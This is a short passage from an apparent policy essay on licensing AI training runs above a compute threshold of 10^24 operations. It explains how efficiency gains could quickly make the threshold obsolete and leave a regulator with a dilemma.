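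After about 25 months at the threefold rate, anyone could train an equally capable model without crossing 10²⁴ operations. At the sixtyfold rate, this would take less than seven months, barely longer than the fastest application. If the agency left the threshold alone, it would still be deciding whether to let the laboratory train a model that everyone else could match without a license. If it lowered the threshold to keep up, other universities and companies would need licenses for work that had been legal without one, and their applications would lengthen the queue.
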